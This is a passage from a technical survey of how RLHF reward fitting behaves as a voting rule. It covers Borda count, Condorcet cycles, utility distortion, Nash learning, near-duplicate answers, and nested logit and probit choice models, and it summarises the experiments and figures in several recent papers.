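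In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) produced this reversal in a language model. They asked Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, to name its favourite colour, and trained it on 2,048 simulated comparisons. Three-fifths of the simulated population ranked the colours blue, red, green, and the rest ranked them red, green, blue, which is the pattern of A, B and C above. After RLHF, the model almost always answered red. When the researchers left green out of the comparisons, it almost always answered blue. The experiment confirms the theory for one-word answers and invented preferences, but does not measure how often real raters disagree in this pattern.

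Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. In the example, the 60% who want A could pretend to prefer C to B. The average win rates would then be 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.5 for C, and A would win.

### Cycles

In the example, A beats both of the other answers, but sometimes no answer beats all the others. Suppose a third of raters rank the answers A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Each rater is consistent, yet two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. This is a *Condorcet cycle*, named after the French philosopher who described it in the eighteenth century.

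Under a single reward, the log odds for each pair equal the difference between two rewards, so around any three answers they cancel:

(r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0

In the cycle, each of the three log odds is ln 2, so they add up to 2.08. The best-fitting single reward scores all three answers equally and predicts 50% for every pair. The log odds can also fail to cancel without a cycle, as in the 60/40 example, where no rewards can reproduce the three win rates.

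In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Jing Dong, Yaoliang Yu and Pascal Poupart show that how much conflict a reward model faces depends on how finely it distinguishes answers. Two answers with the same features get the same score. Suppose that, in the cycle, A is polite, B is detailed, and C is both. If politeness is the model's only feature, A and C get the same score. A beats B two times in three and C beats B one time in three, so polite answers as a group beat B exactly half the time, and the cycle disappears. If the model also has a feature for detail, all three answers are distinct and the cycle remains, so no assignment of scores can fit it.

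Dong and colleagues compare a reward model's loss with that of an ideal model that predicts every win rate exactly, and divide the gap into two parts. The *embedding loss* comes from treating different answers as the same, and the *agreement cost* comes from comparisons that no single score can reconcile. Richer features reduce the embedding loss but tend to increase the agreement cost. In the example, adding the second feature replaces an embedding loss of 0.057 per comparison with an agreement cost of the same size.

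The researchers measured both parts on simulated data and on three human preference datasets: joke ratings (Jester), sushi rankings (Sushi), and judgements of chatbot conversations (MT-Bench). As they used more dimensions of a pretrained text encoder, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions. Cycles alone can't explain why it then rose, because a richer representation can always reproduce the scores of a coarser one, so the total could not have risen with a perfect fit. The rise presumably reflects how the researchers fitted or restricted the rewards.

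Agreement cost also doesn't count cycles, since it is positive in the 60/40 example, which has none. So it is still unclear how often cycles occur among people who rate language models. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites a theoretical result that, with just three raters, the probability of at least one cycle somewhere among the answers approaches 1 as the number of answers grows. But three people who rank only three answers at random produce a cycle 5.6% of the time, and people who share some values should usually do so less often.

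### Why choices may not reveal average utility

A developer might care less about what the majority prefers than about average utility, which counts how much each person gains or loses. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of an assistant that advises American high school students on college applications. Most of its users are well off and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students. For poorer users, the information may determine whether they can afford college. Mentioning the grant has the higher average utility, but most raters vote against it.

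Comparisons may not contain the information needed to correct this. Each of the two populations below makes exactly the choices in the 60/40 example, provided that raters always choose the answer they value more:

| Population | Utilities of the 60% | Utilities of the 40% | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A 1, B 0.9, C 0 | A 0, B 1, C 0.5 | A 0.60, B 0.94, C 0.20 |
| 2 | A 1, B 0.1, C 0 | A 0.8, B 1, C 0.9 | A 0.92, B 0.46, C 0.36 |

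B is the best answer for one population and A for the other, so any method that uses only the choices must get one of them wrong. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from choices of this kind, even with unlimited data. The Bradley–Terry fit recovers that order when individual departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer (with mild conditions on its shape). This condition fails if opinions about the Pell Grant advice vary more than opinions about other advice.

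One person's noisy choices reveal how strong their preferences are, but pooling many people's choices hides much of this. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) describes a population in which 70% of people value an answer 1 point more than the alternative, while the rest value it much less. If the minority values it 5 points less, the average gap is −0.8. Under the logit model, the majority chooses the answer 73% of the time and the minority 0.7% of the time, so the answer wins 51% of comparisons and gets the higher reward. If the minority's dislike doubled to 10 points, the average gap would drop to −2.3, but the win rate would barely change because the minority already almost never chooses the answer.

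Aouad and colleagues prove that when the differences between answers' features are normally distributed, each rater's weight in the fit equals the average variance of their choices. A choice with probability p has variance p(1 − p), so raters with strong preferences get less weight than raters who are nearly indifferent.

Their alternative, the *sign estimator*, replaces the logarithmic loss with a count of the choices that a reward predicts wrongly. The best reward then agrees with the majority on as many pairs as possible. If tastes are spread symmetrically around the average, the majority always prefers the answer with the higher average utility, so the method recovers the right order. Aouad and colleagues tested it on simulated personas based on real users, without assuming symmetry. The reward's disagreement with the population's average preferences fell from 12% of comparisons to 8%.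 The method would not help in the 70/30 example, where tastes are lopsided and the majority favours the answer with the lower average utility.

### Letting raters differ

Economists usually model differences in taste with a mixed logit, which estimates how the weights people place on an option's features are distributed across the population. McFadden and Train proved in 2000 that, under mild conditions, a mixed logit can approximate any random utility model as closely as we like. *MixDPO* (2026) cites this result and applies the mixed logit to DPO by letting the strength of preferences vary. But if that strength is always positive, raters agree on which answer is better and differ only in how consistently they choose it.

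A *latent class* model assumes that there are a few types of rater, each with its own utility. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) uses this idea to train a separate language model for each type, without knowing which raters belong to which type. Its algorithm, EM-DPO, alternates between estimating the probability that each rater belongs to each type and training the models. Suppose there are two equally common types, and the current models give one rater's recorded choices probabilities of 0.34 and 0.06. The probability that this rater belongs to the first type is then 0.34/(0.34 + 0.06), or 85%. The algorithm retrains both models, weighting this rater's choices by 0.85 for the first model and 0.15 for the second, and then estimates the probabilities again.

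Suppose each rater makes only one choice between two answers, and half the raters like long answers while the other half have exactly the opposite taste. Every comparison of a long answer with a short one then splits 50/50, just as it would if nobody cared about length, so no amount of this data can distinguish the two populations. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) studies whether a split reflects lasting differences between raters, ties that a forced choice hides, or both.

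Asking raters to choose among three answers can reveal disagreement that pairwise comparisons hide. Suppose the utilities of a long, a medium and a short answer are 2, 0 and −2 for half the raters, and −2, 0 and 2 for the other half. Every pair splits 50/50, just as it would if nobody cared about length. But when raters choose from all three, the long and short answers each win 44% of the time and the medium one wins 12%, whereas each would win a third of the time if nobody cared about length. Chidambaram and colleagues apply a theorem from econometrics by which one choice from three options per person is enough to determine the whole distribution of tastes, provided that utility is a weighted sum of known features, those features vary enough, and people's tastes don't affect which options they see.

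Developers can also collect many choices from each rater and record who made them. In the same example, 40% of raters would choose the long answer over the medium one and the medium over the short one. If nobody cared about length, only 25% would make both choices. But to determine one person's weights completely, a developer needs at least as many varied comparisons from that person as there are features, and a reward model may have thousands of features.

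Chidambaram and colleagues tested their method on three simulated personalities, two of which had opposite tastes. Each simulated user made one choice. The table shows how often the best model for each personality ranked a pair of phrases correctly:

| Training method | Personality 1 | Its opposite | Personality 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 53% | 51% | 67% |
| EM-DPO, choices from two | 52% | 55% | 65% |
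| EM-DPO, choices from three | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Separate DPO models, types known | 76% | 77% | 71% |

Choices from three options helped the two opposed groups and slightly hurt the other one, but knowing the types in advance helped far more. In another test, based on opinion polls from four countries, each simulated user made 32 choices. EM-DPO was more accurate than ordinary DPO for two countries and less accurate for the other two, by at most three percentage points.

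Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a method for detecting disagreement without sorting raters into types. Their reward model gives each answer a distribution of scores instead of a single score, for example a normal distribution with its own mean and variance. They tested it on a public dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of a set of *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to make a model give harmful answers. With distributions, a developer can compare answers by a score near the bottom of each range, which penalises answers that divide the raters. In the best version, this reduced the share of jailbreaks where the harmful answer scored higher to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%.

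### Training without a single score

A *general preference model* reads two answers together and predicts how often raters prefer one to the other. Because it doesn't score each answer separately, it can represent a cycle, such as raters preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. But without separate scores, there is no reward to maximize. *Nash learning from human feedback*, which Rémi Munos and colleagues introduced in 2023, instead treats training as a game between two language models, each trained to write answers that raters prefer to the other's. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, in which no opponent can win more than half the comparisons against either model.

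Maura-Rivero and colleagues show that this equilibrium corresponds to a voting rule called *maximal lotteries*, which gives each answer a probability of being picked instead of selecting a single winner. If one answer beats every other by a majority, the rule always picks it. In the symmetric cycle, it picks each answer a third of the time. In an uneven cycle where A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 70% and C beats A 65%, it picks A 44% of the time, B 33% and C 22%.

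In the experiment with colours, Maura-Rivero and colleagues also trained a copy of Gemma with a method from this family. This copy almost always answered blue, whether or not the comparisons included green. When the simulated preferences formed a cycle, it named each colour about a third of the time, while the model trained with RLHF settled on green, which was no more popular than the other colours. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), which proposes training a model by having it compete against itself, gives an example with three answers in which DPO never selects the equilibrium.

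Following the majority also has a drawback. In the 60/40 example, Nash learning always outputs A, which 40% of raters like least. For population 1 in the table of utilities, A gives an average utility of 0.60, while B would give 0.94.

### How much utility can be lost?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this kind of loss. An alignment method's *distortion* is the worst-case ratio, over all populations, of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means the method may achieve only half the best achievable average utility. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person's choices follow the logit with the same β, but they let people's utilities differ in any way within that range.

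If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

Nash learning matches this limit when there is enough data:

| β | How often a person chooses an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Guaranteed share of the best average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 92% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 39% |
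| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 20% |

More consistent raters make the guarantee worse, because their choices carry less information about how much they care. If choice probabilities rose in a straight line with the difference in utility, we could calculate average utilities exactly from win rates, but the logistic curve bends, so some information is lost. The curve's steepest slope, at a difference of 0, is m = β/4, and its average slope between differences of 0 and 1 is k = σ(β) − 1/2. The limit on distortion is m/k.

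Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, set out the argument for the upper bound in a few steps. For any two utilities u and v between 0 and 1, the shape of the curve guarantees that

2σ(β(u − v)) − 1 ≤ 2(m·u − k·v)

Let u be a person's utility for an answer from the Nash model, and v their utility for an answer from the best possible model. The left side, averaged over people and answers, is the Nash model's win rate minus its loss rate. This difference can't be negative, because no opponent beats the Nash model more than half the time. So m times the Nash model's average utility is at least k times the best possible average, which means the best possible average is at most m/k times the Nash model's.

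With no limit on how far the model may move from its starting point, RLHF's distortion is at least about β when β is large, twice that of Nash learning. With a limit on the KL divergence, it can grow exponentially with β. It can be unbounded if developers don't draw the two answers in a comparison independently. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis.

These are worst cases, and distortion may be much lower with actual preferences. Brodkey and colleagues used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person, and measured distortion separately for several groups of people. The worst-off group had an average distortion of 1.28 under Nash learning, meaning that it got 78% of the utility it would have got from its best fixed mix of coffees. When they let the mix depend on which groups a person belonged to, the highest group average fell to 1.08. Developers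 who know something about their users can therefore avoid some of the loss by giving different people different answers.

### When RLHF does respect majorities

Xiao and colleagues ask why RLHF works so well if it violates so many axioms of voting theory. They argue that developers usually collect only one label for each pair of answers, so every recorded win rate is either 0 or 1. An answer's average win rate is then the share of other answers it beat. An answer that beat all the others has an average of 1, and no other answer can match that. Voting theorists call ranking by this share the *Copeland rule*, and it satisfies pairwise majority consistency.

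But the "majority" on each pair is then a single rater. In the 60/40 example, suppose a different, randomly chosen rater judges each pair. A beats both rivals 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), B beats both 40% of the time, and in the remaining 24% of cases the three labels form a cycle. A therefore comes first less often than B, even though most people prefer A to each of the others. A reward model that pools labels across similar prompts would also, in effect, be fitting frequencies between 0 and 1 again, so the argument for Borda count would apply again. If a dataset has only two answers per prompt, however, there is no third answer to the same prompt that could reverse the order or complete a cycle.

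When several raters judge each pair, Xiao and colleagues recommend replacing their labels with the majority's choice before fitting the reward. In the example, A would then count as beating B and C every time and would rank first. But a vote of 51 to 49 would count as much as a unanimous one, so the gaps between fitted rewards would no longer reflect how many raters preferred each answer. Dong and colleagues mention another method, by Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), which reweights the Bradley–Terry loss so that the ranking satisfies both Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency.

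None of these methods can correct for an unrepresentative group of raters. Rawat points out that a reward fitted to such a group's pooled labels implicitly combines the preferences of its members, not those of society. If the college assistant's developers asked only well-off students to rate its answers, even a method that recovered their average utility perfectly would give lower scores to answers that mention the Pell Grant.

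## What happens when answers are near-duplicates or are offered in larger sets?

The voting examples treated A, B and C as distinct answers, but language models often write the same answer several times in slightly different words. The logit handles these near-duplicates badly, especially when raters choose from more than two options.

### Red bus, blue bus

In the standard version of Debreu's 1960 objection to Luce's axiom, half the commuters in a town drive to work and half take a red bus. The bus company then adds a blue bus with the same route, timetable and fare. Nobody cares about the colour, so the drivers should keep driving and the bus passengers should split evenly, leaving 50% of commuters driving and 25% on each bus.

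The logit model instead predicts that the share of drivers falls from 50% to 33%. The car and the red bus had equal shares, so they have equal systematic utilities, and the blue bus has the same utility as the red one. Three equal utilities give three equal shares. This result follows from Luce's IIA, which holds the odds of car against red bus at 1 to 1 when the true odds have moved to 2 to 1. With nine colours of bus, the predicted share of drivers would be 10%.

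The error comes from treating the noise as independent. The logit gives each bus its own Gumbel draw, and the commuter takes whichever colour has the higher draw. The higher of two Gumbel draws behaves like a single draw shifted up by ln 2, or 0.69, and a lead of 0.69 gives the buses a joint share of 67%. When Yellott offered ten of every drink, all the drinks gained the same shift and it cancelled, but here it doesn't cancel because only the bus gains it.

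But much of what the noise represents, such as a commuter's dislike of crowds or a long walk to the stop, applies to both buses. If the two buses share one draw of the noise, adding the second colour leaves the car's share at 50%. Random utility theory allows shared noise, so Debreu's example is an objection only to the assumption that the noise is independent.

### Dog, cat, feline

Xu and colleagues give a text version of the problem. A language model has to guess a person's favourite pet, and half of people prefer dogs. If the options are "dog" and "cat", each is right half the time. If "feline" is added, a logit model with equal rewards gives each word a probability of one third. But the new word doesn't change how many people prefer dogs, so "dog" should still have a probability of one half, and "cat" and "feline" a quarter each.

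How much noise real answers share depends on its source. A taste for cats raises the utility of both "cat" and "feline", as does a detail missing from the prompt, but a misclick affects only one of them. Near-duplicates therefore cause the most trouble when the noise represents differences between people.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that a language model's answers to a prompt tend to cluster around a few ideas, each of which can appear in many near-duplicates, such as paraphrases, reordered explanations, or longer and shorter versions. The number of versions of an idea in a dataset depends as much on how the developers sampled and filtered the answers as on what people like.

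### How the majority's favourite can lose

Besides misjudging shares, the logit can rank the less popular kind of answer first. Suppose raters choose the best of three answers, two detailed and one brief. Sixty per cent of raters prefer detailed answers and have no preference between the two, while 40% prefer brief ones. Each detailed answer then wins 30% of the time, and the brief one wins 40%. The logit therefore gives the brief answer a higher reward than either detailed answer, by ln(0.4/0.3), or about 0.29.

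If the same raters had seen only one answer of each kind, the detailed one would have won 60% of the time, a log-odds lead of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. Adding the second detailed answer split the majority's vote and reversed the order.

Training then optimizes for the reversed ranking. If the starting model writes detailed answers two thirds of the time and the KL weight τ is 0.1, the best model under the fitted reward writes them only 10% of the time.

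Xu and colleagues work out when this happens. They assume that raters always choose an answer of the kind they like if there is one, that the reward model gives all answers of one kind the same score, and that the starting model draws every answer in a query independently. Let m be the share of the starting model's answers that are of the majority's kind, and n the number of answers per query. The less popular kind gets the higher reward if the majority's share of raters is below

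(m − mⁿ) / (1 − mⁿ − (1 − m)ⁿ)

This expression is the average share of majority-type answers in the queries that contain both kinds. If both kinds had equal rewards, the logit would predict that majority-type answers win that share of those queries. When they win a smaller share, fitting lowers their reward.

Take a starting model that favours the majority's kind 80% of the time, so m is 0.8. With three answers, four in five of the mixed queries contain two majority-type answers and one of the other kind, and the rest contain the reverse. The average share is 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.60. For other sizes the formula gives:

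| Answers per query | Share of raters that the majority must exceed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 60% |
| 4 | 66% |
| 10 | 78% |

In their simulations, the majority was 60% of raters and m was 0.8. With three answers that majority sits exactly on the threshold, so the theorem doesn't apply, and with unlimited data both kinds would get equal rewards. With four answers it falls short. Xu and colleagues prove that the trained model's share of majority-type answers then shrinks to zero as the data grow. (In their setup the KL penalty also becomes relatively weaker with more data. With a fixed τ the share would fall without vanishing.)

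The failure is perverse because it comes from a starting model that already leans towards what most people want. If m were 0.5, the threshold would be 50% for any number of answers.

DPO fails under the same condition when raters choose from three or more answers. Xu and colleagues add that the wider family of methods containing IPO has the same weakness.

### One prompt, four answers

To see whether this happens with a real reward model, Xu and colleagues used a single prompt, "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 tended to answer just "no", and GPT-4 tended to add a line about who Oppenheimer was. There were two training sets of 800 queries each. Each query had one answer from each model in the first set, and one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4 in the second.

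GPT-4 also simulated the raters. The researchers told it to choose as someone who wanted to learn more about the question in 70% of cases, and as someone who wanted a concise answer in the rest. It picked a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time in both sets.

The reward model, built on a small version of Google's PaLM 2, then predicted choices in 1,000 new pairs. After training on pairs, it was right about 70% of the time. After training on sets of four, its accuracy fell below 50%, worse than guessing, and it tended to score the GPT-3.5 answers higher. This happened because three GPT-4 answers that share 70% of the choices win about 23% each, while the lone GPT-3.5 answer wins 30%.

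This is good evidence that the failure persists in a neural network that could, in principle, have scored the answers differently. We can learn little from it about how often the failure occurs with people, because a language model made all the choices and the researchers fixed the ratio at three to one, which is just enough to cause the reversal. They report similar results for other prompts.

Larger sets occur in practice. Xu and colleagues mention software that suggests several replies to a customer service agent, who sends one of them. The developers can then train on these choices.

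### Why pairs mostly escape

Reward models trained on pairs largely avoid this failure. When a pair contains both kinds of answer, it has exactly one of each. The threshold in the formula is therefore 50%, whichever kind of answer the starting model produces more often, and the kind the majority prefers always gets the higher reward. Xu and colleagues accept that the flaw is not pronounced with pairs, but they argue that it makes the standard method fragile, because a small change to the query or the algorithm can bring the failure back.

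One suggested heuristic is to split a choice from a larger set into pairs. Whether this helps depends on what raters report. If they rank all the answers, as raters did for InstructGPT, the 60% who like detail place both detailed answers above the brief one, so each detailed answer wins 60% of its pairs against the brief one. If raters only pick the best answer, and the developer records it as beating each of the others, the brief answer beats a given detailed one 40 times for every 30 it loses. The fitted gap is again ln(4/3) in favour of the brief answer.

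Two other methods fail even with pairs. One is *inclusive learning*, which aims for a model that writes each kind of answer as often as people prefer it. It treats the probability of a text as its strength in Luce's formula, as does the reading of reward as a log probability. Suppose 60% of people prefer an idea that can be worded in 10 ways, and 40% prefer one that can be worded in 100. To match these choices, each wording of the popular idea must be 1.5 times as probable as each wording of the other idea. The popular idea then has a total weight of 10 × 1.5 = 15 against 100, so the model expresses it only 13% of the time instead of 60%.

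The other method is *sequence likelihood calibration* (SLiC), which adjusts the model until the preferred text is more probable than the rejected one by a set margin. Xu and colleagues prove that under both methods the popular idea's share goes to zero as the number of ways to express the other idea grows. They expect a bias towards long answers, because an idea that takes a thousand words has far more phrasings than one that takes ten.

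DPO avoids this problem with pairs because it compares each text's probability under the trained model with its probability under the starting model. If the starting model already spreads an idea's probability over 100 phrasings, each phrasing starts out rare, so the number of phrasings doesn't affect the ratio of the two probabilities.

### Clones can still shift a reward fitted to pairs

Comparing answers in pairs protects against vote-splitting when there are only two kinds of answer. With three or more kinds, and raters who disagree, near-duplicates can change the ranking in another way, because the Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by their average win rate and a copy of an answer makes every comparison with that answer count twice.

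Voting theorists call candidates *clones* if no voter ranks anyone else between them, and a voting rule is *independent of clones* if adding a clone cannot change which group of clones wins. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) notes that Borda count badly violates this condition. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, construct an example with three groups of raters whose majorities form a cycle. A beats B 64% of the time, B beats C 64%, and C beats A 55%. Adding an exact copy of C changes the average win rates (counting a comparison with oneself as half a win) as follows:

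| Answer | Average win rate | After adding a copy of C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 53% | 51% |
| B | 50% | 53% |
| C | 47% | 48% |

B overtakes A because B usually beats C and A usually loses to C. This violates Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which requires that the ranking of A and B not depend on other answers, here the paraphrase C.

A developer can merge exact copies before training, but paraphrases are harder to find. Procaccia and colleagues therefore ask for *robustness to approximate clones*, which the standard fit lacks. Under this requirement, if a new answer is close enough to an existing one, the two should get nearly the same reward and no other reward should change much.

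One way to correct for near-duplicates is to weight the answers. Each answer becomes a point in a space where similar texts lie close together, and its weight is the share of the space that lies nearer to it than to any other answer in the data. Training then multiplies the loss for each comparison by the weights of both answers. In one illustration, three answers sit at three corners of a square, with weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. When a fourth answer is placed right beside the last one, the two together weigh 0.42, up from 0.375. If every answer counted equally, that corner's share of the total weight would have risen from a third to a half.

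Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted fit is robust to approximate clones, provided that raters' utilities change smoothly across the space and there are enough comparisons of every pair. They also tested it on descriptions of Paris, using GPT-4o-mini to write the descriptions and to simulate three types of rater who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the standard fit, descriptions centred on romance had the highest average reward, but after near-copies were added to the data, those centred on art did. With the weighted fit, the averages barely changed.

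The researchers present this as a single instance and don't claim to know how common clones are in practice. They doubt that ordinary answers to that prompt would divide so neatly by topic. The guarantee also depends on the chosen space. Halpern and colleagues point out that the developer has to specify when two answers count as close, instead of detecting duplicates. Changing one word from "safe" to "unsafe" may move an answer only a short distance in the space but make a large difference to the rater.

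Maximal lotteries, the voting rule behind Nash learning, are unaffected by exact clones. Raters have no reason to prefer one copy to another, and Maura-Rivero and colleagues show that training still reaches the maximal lottery if people choose at random between answers they value equally. Approximate clones, however, can change the lottery no matter how close they are, according to Halpern and colleagues. Suppose answer A and a paraphrase of it both beat every other answer. If 50.1% of raters prefer the paraphrase, adding it moves the lottery from always picking A to always picking the paraphrase. This switch hardly matters to a reader, but it violates the formal condition on approximate clones.

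Clones also distort models that use the logit formula to make their own choices from a list. In *Clone-Invariant Choice Heads* (2026), adding five paraphrased copies cut one such model's accuracy from 88% to 56%. Discounting similar options recovered 17 points for a different model, and changing how the first model reads the options recovered 18. However, the second result has overlapping confidence intervals, the gain on another dataset was only 3 points, and neither fix helped a third model.

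### Nested logit

Choice modellers have dealt with similar options since the 1970s by changing the noise instead of the weights. McFadden's *nested logit* sorts the options into groups, called nests, whose members share part of their noise. Each nest has a parameter λ between 0 and 1, and its strength is

(sum of exp(V(i)/λ) over every option i in the nest)^λ

The probability of choosing from a nest is that nest's strength divided by the total strength of all nests. Within the nest, the choice follows an ordinary logit with utilities V(i)/λ. *Learning in Random Utility Models Via Online Decision Problems* (2021) gives the general version.

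When λ is 1, this is the plain logit. As λ approaches 0, the options in the nest come to share all their noise. If every V is 0, the car has a strength of 1 and the nest of two buses has a strength of 2^λ. The car's share is then 33% when λ is 1, 41% when it is 0.5 and 48% when it is 0.1.

Putting the two detailed answers in one nest repairs the earlier example in the same way. The fitted lead of a detailed answer over the brief one is ln(1.5) − λ·ln 2, which rises from −0.29 when λ is 1 to 0.41 as λ approaches 0. But every λ fits the choices of 30%, 30% and 40% equally well, so those choices don't determine which lead is right. The developer also needs choices from sets of another size, such as the 60/40 split when raters see one answer of each kind.

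Nests are hard to choose for text. *Learning Structure in Nested Logit Models* (2020) notes that an analyst must normally specify them in advance, and proposes estimating them together with the other parameters. A transport planner can group the same few options for years, but every prompt brings a new set of answers to group. *Behavioral Foundations of Nested Stochastic Choice and Nested Logit* (2021) also observes that similarity in this model is all or nothing, and that Luce's IIA still holds among the options within a nest. If a nest contains a detailed answer, its paraphrase and a third detailed answer on another theme, the model treats all three as equally similar.

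In machine learning, *Beyond Softmax* (2025) replaces the logit with nested logit in algorithms that learn by trial and error which option gives the highest reward, so that they can handle options that depend on one another. This changes how the algorithm chooses, but a reward model would need the same change in its assumptions about how raters choose.

### Correlated probit and the best of three

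The probit model represents degrees of similarity by giving each pair of options its own correlation, which is close to 1 for two paraphrases and below 0 for answers that appeal to opposite tastes. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) prove that comparisons between pairs are never enough to estimate those correlations, however many there are.

The case of equal average utilities shows why. If two options have the same average, each beats the other half the time, whether their noise is independent, identical or opposed. Pairs therefore look the same under every set of correlations. Choices from three options do not. Suppose the car and the two buses have equal averages and equal amounts of noise, and the car's noise is independent of the buses':

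| Correlation between the buses | Car against either bus | Car chosen from all three |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 38% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 45% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |

When the average utilities differ, the probit for three options has four unknowns once we fix the zero point and the unit of utility. Comparing the options in pairs gives only three frequencies, so they leave one unknown undetermined.

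Choices of the best of three options provide the missing information. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues first use them to find how often each full ranking occurs. For example, tea beats milk in three of the six possible rankings of coffee, tea and milk, and tea comes first in two of those three. The third is coffee, tea, milk, so its frequency is how often tea beats milk minus how often tea is chosen as the best of three. The researchers prove that these ranking frequencies determine all the averages and correlations, for any number of options.

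The amount of data needed grows roughly with the square of the number of options, and no method can do much better. The guarantee also assumes that no order of three options is very rare. Halving the probability of the rarest order multiplies the theorem's upper bound on the number of observations needed by nearly 17 million, though far fewer may be enough. Because each prompt to a language model has its own answers, a developer would have to predict correlations from the text instead of estimating each one separately.

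In a test of the method, a model received a person's ranking of four options and predicted which of two others the person would prefer. A logit can't use that ranking, because it treats the noise on each option as unrelated. On artificial data with equal averages and strong correlations, the logit was right 50% of the time, a probit trained on pairs 50%, and a probit trained on choices among three options 79%.

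With real preferences, the advantage nearly disappeared. On one set of sushi rankings, the probit trained on choices from three was right 68% of the time, compared with 66% for the logit. On jokes, films and a second set of sushi data, the two were within about a percentage point of each other. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues attribute the small gain to strong differences in average popularity, which already predict most choices. The probit trained on pairs did slightly worse than the logit on every real dataset, presumably because it fitted correlations that can't be determined from pairs.

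The correlations looked sensible. The correlation was 0.56 between *Spider-Man* and its sequel, and −0.41 between *Memento* and *Pearl Harbor*. Correlations also matter more for some decisions than for prediction. When the models were used to select the best menu of two kinds of sushi, the logit selected fatty tuna and ordinary tuna, which appeal to much the same people. The probit trained on choices from sets of three paired a tuna with sea urchin, which divides opinion, and more of the test group found a favourite on that menu. The same problem arises when a chatbot offers users two drafts to choose from. Selecting them using a reward model with independent noise would tend to produce two versions of the most popular draft.

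### Training on ranked choices

*Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) presents *ranked choice preference optimization* (RCPO), a general method for training language models directly on choices from larger sets. It takes any suitable model of how people pick the best answer, or the best few in order, and replaces the rewards in that model's formula with DPO's implied rewards, u(y) = τ·ln(π(y)/π₀(y)). The developer then maximises the likelihood of the recorded choices.

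With the logit, the loss for a single best choice is

loss = −ln(exp(u(chosen)) / (sum of exp(u(k)) over every answer k in the set))

When people choose the best two answers, the model treats the second pick as another logit choice from the answers that remain. The loss for a single choice is the same as the version of DPO that Xu and colleagues prove can favour the minority's answer, except in how it sets the KL weight. Like any logit, it keeps Luce's independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which means that the relative odds of choosing one answer over another don't depend on which other answers are offered.

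Tang and Feng's other example is a *Mallows* model, which uses only the order of the answers. Its parameter φ lies between 0 and 1, and an answer with d better answers in the set is chosen with probability proportional to φ^d. With φ at 0.5, the best of three answers is chosen 57% of the time, the second 29% and the third 14%. In a pair, the better answer is chosen 67% of the time, however much better it is. The model violates Luce's IIA because a new answer ranked between two others changes their relative odds, but it doesn't account for similarity between answers. When three answers are chosen 30%, 30% and 40% of the time, the best-fitting order follows those frequencies, so the brief answer again comes first.

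The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with these losses and with older ones, including SimPO, a variant of DPO that adjusts for length. A language model judged the results against GPT-4 answers on two sets of prompts, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard:

| Training method | Feedback | AlpacaEval wins | AlpacaEval wins, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairs | 40.2% | 41.2% | 32.6% |
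| SimPO | Pairs | 38.8% | 44.2% | 33.5% |
| Logit | Best of a set | 48.1% | 41.3% | 35.6% |
| Mallows | Pairs | 48.7% | 39.3% | 36.5% |
| Mallows | Best two of a set | 53.0% | 42.0% | 37.2% |

With the logit, moving from pairs to larger sets raised the raw AlpacaEval win rate by about 8 points but hardly changed the length-adjusted rate, so longer answers probably explain much of the rise. The Mallows model also did well with pairs alone, which suggests that the choice model mattered at least as much as set size. On a second language model, Gemma-2-9B-it, the Mallows version with the best two answers beat DPO on the raw win rate but lost to it on the length-adjusted rate. In the version of the paper presented at ICLR 2026, Tang and Feng add a third language model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, test on other kinds of prompts, and report that the method consistently beats its competitors.

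None of these experiments tests the red bus problem. A reward model supplied all the feedback by scoring the answers to each prompt and ranking them by score. This produces one fixed order per prompt, so two paraphrases can't split a majority's vote. That could happen if people with different tastes were choosing from the same sets.

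## How can the model be checked against preference data?

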